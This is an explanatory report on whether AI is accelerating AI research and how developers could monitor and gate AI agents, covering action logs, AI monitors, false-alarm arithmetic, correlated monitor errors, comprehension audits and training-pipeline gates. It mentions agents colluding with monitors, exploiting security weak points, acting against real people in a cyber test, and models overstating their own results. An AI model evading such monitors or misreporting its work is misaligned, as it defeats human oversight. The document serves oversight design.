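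METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic could date each model from the day most employees got access to it, so the data included models the company had never released. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller models gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7, and that adding the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

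Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic's progress in the last year would have taken roughly two years. The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

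Nearly all of the baseline falls after the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024, so Anthropic's recent pace is about twice a rate that had already increased. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's recent pace is between three and four times the pace of 2022 to early 2024.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading. We can't tell from the public data which explanation is right. The eight-month response loop from the earlier example needs a margin of about eleven months if the factor is 1.4 and about fifteen if it is 1.9.

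METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks that other factors probably played a part in late 2025, and it calls the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain. Any such figure has to come from judgement, because there is no otherwise identical company where researchers work without Claude to compare Anthropic with.

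According to the assessment, the real acceleration might be higher, for example because AI is closer to automating research than it appears, or lower, for example because the baseline was unusually slow. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes the index less reliable as the question becomes more pressing. It is also unclear how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work.

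Even so, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The result is more persuasive because the evaluators did not expect it. It is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence that the factor is 1.9 rather than 1.5. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace, so METR's interval alone could not establish whether the company had crossed it.

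### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Other evidence from the same autumn seems to conflict with this. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

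In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, a much looser sense of the term than full automation. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also published in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

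Public records of research give another reason for doubt. In August, METR (2026) checked whether people were finding better algorithms for optimisation problems faster than before, and found no appreciable acceleration overall. METR called this somewhat puzzling, because one group had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known result on all five problems it tried, at trivial cost.

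### Why the results can all be true

Epoch AI's test is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because helping a researcher is very different from replacing one. An agent could do very badly on a test of invention and still be valuable in an office. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and an agent completes each with a probability of 46 per cent, the rate OpenAI reports. If successes are independent and nobody helps, the agent finishes the whole project about once in 2,400 attempts. If a researcher repairs each failure before the next task begins, the project always gets finished, and about 30 per cent sooner on the assumptions used above.

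This is consistent with METR's view, reported in Bot Mutiny, that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A company can therefore double its pace even if its agents cannot invent a good training method by themselves.

Google DeepMind's two statements are also compatible, at least in part. If the growing difficulty of finding good ideas would have slowed progress to 80 per cent of its old rate, but AI raised that slower rate by a quarter, the index would rise as fast as before. The speed-up factor would be 1, even though a fifth of the progress would be due to AI. An index that shows whether a company has accelerated therefore can't show what would have happened without AI.

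Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the company's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon, which credited computing and organisation. He may have had later models in mind, or the company's view may have changed within weeks. The October figures deserve more weight than an interview remark because the company would have had to measure something to produce them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that AI writes most of their code, but only one of them shows a clear acceleration. This is probably the best available evidence that the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to the pace of research. The contrast may reflect differences in the companies' staff, chips and habits, and some of it may come from their use of different indices.

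METR's search of the public record is the hardest result to dismiss. Frontier developers keep their best methods secret, so the search would miss improvements made inside them, but AI ought to help outsiders with optimisation too. AI may mainly speed up the engineering around research, such as running and repairing experiments, which matters more to a company with tens of thousands of chips than to someone looking for a better algorithm. If so, the acceleration at frontier developers may not spread to other sciences at the same rate.

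Toner and colleagues found that experts interpreted the same use of AI in research differently. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A speed-up factor of 2 is consistent with both views. The two groups differ on whether agents will start to succeed at tests like Epoch AI's. The dashboard should therefore include that test next to the index, and the test should be repeated with methods too new for the models to know. People should grade the results, because Epoch AI found that the models' own write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

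### Who should see the dashboard

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

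METR quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, especially for people who want AI to develop more slowly. A table of which parts of training had improved most would show every rival where to look for similar gains, so publishing it could speed up the whole industry.

But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given deletion serves. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion or offer a different interpretation of the hidden evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

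Readers therefore have to rely heavily on trust in METR, which has been open about the strains on that trust. Bot Mutiny lists several. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. An independent check would have been especially useful because computing allocation is one of the three things Anthropic proposes to report to the public.

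Companies also have conflicting incentives when they report a speed-up factor, because a high one may impress investors but can trigger obligations under the company's own safety policy. Brinsa describes how wording can matter near the threshold for those obligations. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions could be accurate, but the public one would have left readers with a different impression.

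Earlier redactions had been less visible. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. By November, METR had published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see what was missing.

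The dispute is easier to resolve if different people see different parts of the dashboard. The public needs the speed-up factor, its baseline and its uncertainty, calculated the same way every time. Publishing the factor would reveal almost nothing about how to train a model, because it is a ratio of two slopes. Developers could publish more sensitive figures after a delay, because a rival gains less from learning about a method a year later, especially when research is moving quickly.

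Delayed disclosure works poorly for forecasts and analyses of bottlenecks, which are most useful before the events they concern. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks, for example, would matter a good deal to a legislature deciding how quickly to act. Governments could see such material in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read the full assessment and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

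Evaluators from a second organisation could also examine the same evidence and publish their own estimate. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If two teams independently estimate a factor near 2, the public will have more reason to believe it, even without seeing the data. If one team estimates 1.4 and the other 1.9, people will at least know that the unpublished evidence is compatible with both.

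## Monitoring what AI agents do

Developers need a system that watches agents' individual commands, file changes and messages, and lets work continue unless something raises an alarm. This system has to be separate from any dashboard on the pace of research, which does not show what a particular agent did. The speed-up factor would stay the same if an agent opened a file it had no permission to read, and a company's pace could double without any agent doing anything forbidden. Evaluators also measure pace over months and across whole models, while an action can be over in a second, so a check on it has to come quickly, ideally before the action takes effect.

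How well such a system can work depends partly on the AI it monitors. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI warned that many monitoring techniques are new and that people do not yet understand their limits well.

### The parts of a monitoring system

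Action monitoring starts with a complete log that the agent cannot edit. The software that carries out the agent's commands should write the log, because an agent's own account may leave things out. Engineers can also make the log tamper-evident, commonly by storing a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so it helps to keep a copy elsewhere.

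Agents' logs can be too long to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single test of agents on AI research that produced almost 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about sixteen working weeks to read them.

Software therefore has to screen the log first. Fixed rules can catch some things, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden website, but judging whether an unusual edit to training code is legitimate requires some understanding of the task. AI models are now commonly used as monitors for this purpose, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results, or both, and can block an action before it does harm. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j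 and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes these monitors, often built from the developer's own models, as the main oversight of agents inside companies. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside each developer to test whether the monitors cover every place where agents run and would detect an agent operating outside the company's control.

A human reviewer then looks at what the monitor has flagged. Reviewers often need AI to help them interpret a long run. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this leaves reviewers a lot of freedom in how they analyse the run, which makes the conclusions harder to reproduce. When a model labels part of a run, their software links the label to the passage it came from so that a reviewer can check it.

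A reviewer who is unsure about an alarm needs someone to escalate it to, and someone in that chain needs the authority to halt the run. That person should not be the manager whose deadline depends on the run. Halting a run also takes preparation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), voluntary advice for developers from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automating enforcement, and building a way to block or terminate an agent quickly.

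The agencies also advise limiting each agent's access to what its task requires and sending any network traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. An agent with fewer permissions can do harm in fewer ways, so there are fewer kinds of harm to monitor for. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to design their security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit its weak points.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

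Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

This is an example of the base-rate problem. When harmful actions are very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

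If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 168 hours of review a day. That is 21 people working eight hours each without a break, or about thirty full-time staff if the agents also run at weekends. Each reviewer would clear 48 alarms a shift and see a real one every two or three shifts. Since almost every alarm they had seen was harmless, they would tend to expect the next one to be harmless too. If they dismissed a third of the true alarms, the system would stop only six of the ten harmful actions, even though the monitor flagged nine.

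The company could set the monitor to flag fewer actions, but the monitor would then usually catch fewer harmful ones too. The catch rates below are illustrative.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | about 210 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | about 21 |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 2 or 3 |

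With a team of two or three people, the monitor misses three harmful actions a day instead of one. That might be acceptable if the worst an agent could do was waste some computing power, but not if it could change the code that trains the next model. It therefore makes sense to set the monitor differently for different kinds of action.

A review team of fixed size also falls behind as agents do more. Ginns and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the number of agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. At the same error rates, eleven times as many actions would produce 11,000 false alarms a day and require about 230 reviewers. Reviewers could avoid some of this work by looking at whole runs, because one odd but harmless behavior may set off hundreds of alarms. A company could also have another AI model check the alarms before a person sees them.

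### Why another monitor may add little

With two monitors, a company can raise an alarm when either of them flags an action, which catches more, or only when both do, which reduces false alarms. How much it gains depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and the chance that both miss a harmful action is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. More generally, if each monitor errs with probability *m* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

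probability that both err = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the monitors always err together. The table applies the formula to two monitors with the error rates in the example.

| Correlation between errors | Alarm if either flags: harmful actions missed / false alarms, per day | Alarm only if both flag: harmful actions missed / false alarms, per day |
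|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 / 2,000 | 1.9 / 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 / 1,500 | 1.45 / 500 |
| 1 | 1 / 1,000 | 1 / 1,000 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm almost eliminates false alarms, and accepting an alarm from either reduces misses to one every ten days. At a correlation of 0.5, each benefit falls by half. At a correlation of 1, the company gets no benefit from paying for a second monitor.

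Two models from the same company probably have strongly correlated errors, since similar data and training tend to produce similar blind spots. Errors should be less correlated between models from different companies, though these models also learn from much of the same public text, and some actions are hard for any model to judge. Pairing a model with a simple list of permitted operations may reduce the overlap more than pairing it with a second model, because the list makes very different mistakes.

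A company can find out these error rates only by testing. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to try to subvert the company's research, to test whether its production oversight would detect the attempt. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted actions, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent. Correlation with the other monitor's errors is even harder to estimate, because there are only five misses to compare. The test also provides little evidence about actions unlike the planted ones, including those of an agent trying to avoid detection.

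### A new schedule under the Ginns design

Ginns and colleagues offer the most complete proposal for monitoring automated AI research. Suppose an agent working under their design finds the cheaper learning rate schedule from the worked example and tries to add it to the recipe for the next full training run.

The agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and can affect things outside it only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software with no AI model. It carries out only operations that people have approved in advance, records each one, and can stop any of them immediately. Because the gateway carries out each action itself, the agent cannot propose one change and make a different one, or continue after being ordered to stop.

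Before the project began, human researchers sorted the actions they expected the agent to take into risk tiers. They classed trying a schedule on a small model as routine, so the agent did that at full speed. Changes to the process that trains the next model, or to the tests that model must pass, were harder to reverse, so they required a written case and human approval.

A monitoring model from the same company checks every action, including the proposed change, before the gateway carries it out. Ginns and colleagues want this monitor to be about as capable as the agent because a weaker one could not check everything. They acknowledge that a monitor so closely related to the agent might share its blind spots or be drawn into colluding with it.

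For this reason, a monitor from a different AI company must also approve the change. It must approve all non-routine work, and it checks a sample of the routine work. The monitor reports to an external review panel. The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. The design also includes internal and external auditors and protection for whistleblowers.

The gateway keeps a tamper-evident record throughout and stores a copy outside the company. If either monitor flags a problem with the schedule, it can immediately freeze the run, and only a person on the external panel can lift the freeze. If neither monitor flags a problem, the schedule goes into the recipe. Even if every earlier check has passed, a person must approve creating the new model and promoting it to further use.

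The design therefore monitors routine work and uses gates to hold other work until people approve it. How much people have to review depends on which actions they count as routine. If one in a thousand of the million daily actions needed a written case, people would have to judge a thousand cases a day and would soon approve them without reading them. If one in a hundred thousand did, they would have ten to judge, which is manageable, but 990 more actions a day would count as routine.

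Suppose the outside monitor samples 5 per cent of routine actions and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones it sees. Even if its errors are independent of those of the company's own monitor, it has only a 4.5 per cent chance of catching a single harmful action that the company's monitor missed. If an agent repeats a harmful action a hundred times, the chance of catching it at least once is 99 per cent. Because sampling reliably finds only repeated harmful behaviour, any action that could be disastrous even once belongs in the higher tier.

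The design stopped three of the five hypothetical incidents. Five cases are far too few to give a success rate, and the people who designed the system also chose the cases and judged the results. Still, the other two incidents got past several layers of checks, even though the exercise was done on paper and assumed that every monitor worked and every official did their job. Broken software and tired staff would make such failures more likely at a real company.

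### Cost, secrets, people and law

The extra computing would be expensive but probably affordable. If the company's own monitor used a fifth as much AI as the agents it watched, it would add $480 a day for the median researcher at OpenAI, who used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Delay may be harder to accept. A two-second check before each action would add more than five and a half hours to a run of 10,000 actions in sequence, so even routine work would be slightly slower. The company could let the most harmless actions proceed and check them afterwards, but it would then sometimes notice harm too late. If only one company accepted these delays, it would also lose ground to its rivals.

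Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A competitor supplies the outside monitor, which has to examine the changes to training that the company most wants to hide from competitors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the same trade-off for human auditors. Access to technical information improves the audit but increases the security risk, while using auditors on the company's own staff exposes less information but makes the audit less independent.

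One answer is to run the outside monitor on isolated machines and let only its verdicts leave. But the monitor's maker would then have to put a valuable model on machines a rival might control, unless both companies trusted a neutral host. An open-weight model would avoid this problem because anyone can already download it, but it might be less capable than the agent it monitors. The outside copy of the record would also attract thieves. The company could encrypt it and deposit the key with the panel, or deposit only codes that would reveal whether the record had been altered, but not what the agent had done.

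The panel would need enough reviewers who understand a frontier company's research, are available at any hour, and don't work for the company. Staffing one seat around the clock takes at least four full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. If every alarm in the base-rate example froze a run, the panel would need about thirty reviewers for a single company, and its backlog would stop a lot of harmless work. Freezes therefore need a much higher threshold of suspicion than ordinary alarms, with the company's own reviewers handling the alarms below it. That would make the panel's job feasible, but it would give the company back some of the judgement the design was supposed to take away.

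Ginns and colleagues say that their outside monitor depends on a willing company or a law that compels it to cooperate. Britain has no such law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The gaps it listed include the lack of controls on internal deployment and training, and of the power to halt deployment. AISI is not a regulator, and the committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

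The American agencies' practices are voluntary too, but some binding rules apply to internal deployment. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues discuss California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice, which call for plans and risk reports. These plans and reports are useful because internal use can last a long time. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. But a duty to report does not give an outsider the right to freeze a training run. A company could grant a panel that right by contract, which would be quicker than legislation, but it could also let the contract lapse.

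### What the UK institute wants inside developers

AISI is trying to improve practice without such powers. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* called for new technical practices and controls inside developers. AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several existing practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development. Testing a model just before public release is too late if it has already spent weeks working on its successor.

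AISI wants to work out these practices with developers and others, so that the practices might later inform formal standards. It is not asking for the power to impose them. This approach should help it get cooperation and technical detail from the companies, but a developer can ignore any practice it finds inconvenient.

The institute had recently paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them before resuming most of its work. If a specialist government body had to add real-time monitoring after an incident, some developers probably don't have enough of it either.

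Developers also cannot install monitoring once and rely on it for years. In AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that make models monitorable, and they report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly warns that detection has not kept pace with what agents can do. A catch rate of 90 per cent measured on one model may therefore overstate the rate for the next, so companies need to repeat the measurement with each generation.

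### Checking that people still understand the work

Monitors can pass a difficult change to a person, but that helps only if the person understands it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test that understanding directly. Most other audits examine the model or the company's procedures.

The auditors preferably come from outside the company and spend an extended period inside it. They need expert technical knowledge of its field. They follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases, and choose particular contributions to audit. A contribution is any piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

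The auditors study the code and records before notifying the team, then schedule a meeting too soon for anyone to learn the subject from scratch. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The researchers may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can explain each important aspect.

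The auditors score five areas. They expect a thorough understanding of the contribution's design, how its software behaves and how the team reached its decisions. They expect good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They do not ask anyone to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands.

For the new learning rate schedule, the team would have to explain how the code changes the rate during training and why they chose this schedule over the agent's other ideas. They should also know how large the saving was and whether any runs gave odd results. They would not have to explain, at the level of the model's parameters, why the schedule works better. The auditors judge what the team understood when it approved the schedule, so anyone who worked out an answer later, while preparing for the meeting, has to say so.

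A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail. A single critical gap means the team fails. The company must then hold back anything that depends on the contribution, including systems deployed internally, until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release work, and the company must withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The result should not affect anyone's performance review, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

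Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work, so they rely on sampling. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, then

probability of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

If 25 per cent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits per quarter will find at least one failure 99 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent would fail, finding one with the same confidence takes 90 audits. A clean result from 17 audits is weak evidence, because all of them would pass about 42 per cent of the time even if the teams behind 5 per cent of contributions did not understand their own work. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore also let auditors pick contributions that look suspicious, for example because people hardly reviewed the code.

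Their own evidence comes from leading open-source AI projects, where code output has risen while human reviewers have written fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. In an older experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, which suggests that audits might help even teams that auditors never visit.

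This evidence makes a loss of understanding plausible but does not measure understanding inside frontier developers. A reviewer might comment less because the code has improved, or because another program has already caught the simple mistakes. The experiments involved people learning something new, whereas the researchers at these companies are mostly experts. The audits could provide better evidence, and a company could start with a small trial before agreeing to any penalties.

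The number of comprehension audits needed to find a widespread problem does not grow with the amount of work, which is one clear advantage over reviewing alarms. Seventeen random audits are as informative about a company that makes 10,000 contributions a quarter as about one that makes 1,000. But the chance that auditors pick any particular contribution falls from 1.7 per cent to 0.17 per cent, so as agents produce more, random audits become less likely to include the most important change.

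## Gates in the development pipeline

A gate is a point in the development pipeline where work stops until it meets stated conditions and someone approves it. If nobody acts, a monitored agent keeps working, whereas work at a gate stays stopped. Random audits would probably miss the new learning rate schedule among 10,000 contributions, but a gate on every change to the next full training run would stop it whether or not it looked suspicious.

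Gates delay harmless work too. If a company trains a model every sixteen weeks and holds each one for a week at each of four gates, a generation takes twenty weeks, a quarter longer. A company can tolerate such delays for a few large decisions but not for a million small ones, so it makes sense to use gates for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, and to monitor the rest. The company also has to write the conditions for passing a gate before the work arrives, because a manager who makes them up with a finished model waiting and a rival about to release will probably find reasons to approve.

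### Staged release and rollback

Software companies have long used a series of small gates called staged release. Engineers give a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users and compare its error rate with the old version's. If the new version looks reliable, they extend it to 10 per cent of users, and then to everyone. If it doesn't, they roll back, returning users to the old version. A fault caught at the first stage affects ten thousand people instead of a million, perhaps for an hour.

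AI developers can borrow much of this. They can give a new model to one team before the rest of the staff, start its agents with few permissions, and keep the old model's parameters so that they can restore it quickly. But a small trial is poor evidence about rare disasters. If an agent takes *n* actions without one, the highest disaster rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from

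(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 actions without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At a million actions a day, that would be 300 disasters a day.

Rollback also works less well for AI. Switching off the new model and restoring the old one does not undo what the new one did outside the company, such as sending messages, publishing code or copying someone's records.

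A successor may also have learned from the model by the time anyone finds the fault. Suppose a company starts using a model internally to grade training data for its successor, whose training begins in week four. In week ten the company discovers that the grades were subtly wrong. Deleting the faulty model does not fix the successor, so the company has to find the data the model graded, replace it and start again, losing six weeks of training. If it kept no record of which model handled which data, it cannot tell how much to throw away. Developers therefore need stricter checks before a model starts work on its successor than a software company needs before an ordinary update.

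### Four places to stop

A developer could put gates at four points.

| Gate | Evidence available by then | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Results from small models, a forecast of the loss | The new model coming into existence |
| Internal deployment | The first tests of the finished model | Staff and agents using it inside the company |
| Work on the successor | Those tests, plus experience of limited internal use | The model influencing the next one |
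| Public release | All of this, plus more outside testing | Customers using or misusing it |

Reviewers know least just before a training run starts, because the model doesn't exist yet and they can't test it. They can still check the training recipe, including the new schedule, and ask whether the company has safeguards ready for a model as strong as forecast.

Companies can easily merge the decision to deploy a model internally with the decision to let it work on its successor, because many of its first users are researchers. The two decisions are worth separating. A company could have a new model answer staff questions or look for security holes for a month, and learn a good deal about its behaviour, before giving it access to training code.

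Public release is the easiest of the four for outsiders to see, and it is the right place to deal with misuse by customers, but it comes too late to deal with automated research. If a company starts using a model internally one week after training and releases it nine weeks later, then at a speed-up factor of 2 it makes as much progress in those nine weeks as it would have made in eighteen at the old rate. Some of that progress comes from using the unreleased model, and the company may already be training the successor by the time of release.

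Some models never reach a release gate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal model, called Model 2 in Anthropic's August risk report, that the company has no plans to release. A rule about public release will never apply to such a model, however much research it does.

Anthropic's most visible recent restraint has the same limitation. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause keeps the models from the public, but it doesn't in itself stop them from helping to build their successors. It might even speed up that work if chips that would have served customers go to research instead.

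### A gate written as a formula

Gates usually rely on human judgement, but a developer can write one as a fixed rule and let software apply it. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that does this for safety training. The system repeatedly tries to make a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers, and keeps an update only if it passes a fixed test.

ReSI begins each round with automated attacks on the current model and uses the ones that work as training material. It then tries several training methods with little compute and runs the promising ones at full scale. GPT-4o proposes and revises the training recipes, while separate software runs the training and applies the gate.

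Let *M*₀ be the original model, *M* the current one and *M*′ a candidate to replace it. ASR is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. BC is the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers, IF is its score for following instructions, and *ε* is a small permitted loss. The candidate passes only if

ASR(*M*) − ASR(*M*′) > 0
BC(*M*′) ≥ BC(*M*₀) − *ε*
IF(*M*′) ≥ IF(*M*₀) − *ε*

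Zheng and colleagues call this a Pareto gate, after the economic term for a change that improves something without making anything else worse. If several candidates pass, ReSI keeps the one that reduces attack success the most. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

The last two conditions compare each candidate with the original model, *M*₀, which limits the total measured loss to *ε* however many rounds there are. If *ε* were two percentage points and ReSI compared each candidate only with its immediate predecessor, ten rounds could add up to a loss of twenty points without any single round breaking the rule. Developers could use the same method in a gate for successive generations of a frontier model.

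The table gives some of the results as percentages. X-Teaming, which ReSI did not use in training, is an attack method spread over several turns of conversation. GPQA-Diamond is a test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Updates accepted | X-Teaming attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | GPQA-Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 83.8 → 86.9 |
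| Ministral | 2 | 100 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 87.4 → 88.4 |
| Safin | 1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 72.2 → 73.7 |

X-Teaming's average success rate fell from 86 to 31 per cent. Its success rate was 57 per cent against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison.

MAGIC, an older training method, did exactly as well as ReSI against X-Teaming on the Qwen model, so the gate doesn't account for all of ReSI's success. But MAGIC reduced the share of harmless requests that Qwen answered from 96 to 92 per cent, and Ministral's to 84 per cent. Both models answered more harmless requests with ReSI than with MAGIC, as one would hope when the gate includes this measure.

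Ministral's science score fell by five points, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by more than three. Ministral still passed because a fixed gate checks only what its designers included, and they had included neither test.

The safety condition is also rather weak, since any gain above zero satisfies it. Measurement error alone will make an update that changes nothing look slightly better than the old model about half the time. With five such updates and independent errors, the chance that at least one meets the condition is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97 per cent. Most of ReSI's gains are much too large to be luck, but a gate for frontier models should require an improvement larger than the test's measurement error.

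Under Chen and colleagues' distinction, ReSI counts as bounded self-refinement because people fixed the search procedure and the gate, and only the model changes. Each of the four runs ended after at most three accepted updates because no further candidate passed. These results are encouraging for short loops with fixed tests, but they are weak evidence about a process that runs for dozens of rounds or can change its own tests.

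### Stopping when something goes wrong

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, published in March, took a different approach. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly improve its work on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering, for up to 20 cycles each. The process stops as soon as one of five things happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
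- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains exceeds a set level
- a cycle satisfies none of the task's constraints, such as a ban on made-up facts
- the number of cycles reaches its maximum
- the Goal Drift Index exceeds 0.44.

The index combines changes in the meaning, statistical pattern, structure and vocabulary of the model's output, with most weight on meaning. Sahoo and colleagues set its threshold from trial runs on a few tasks.

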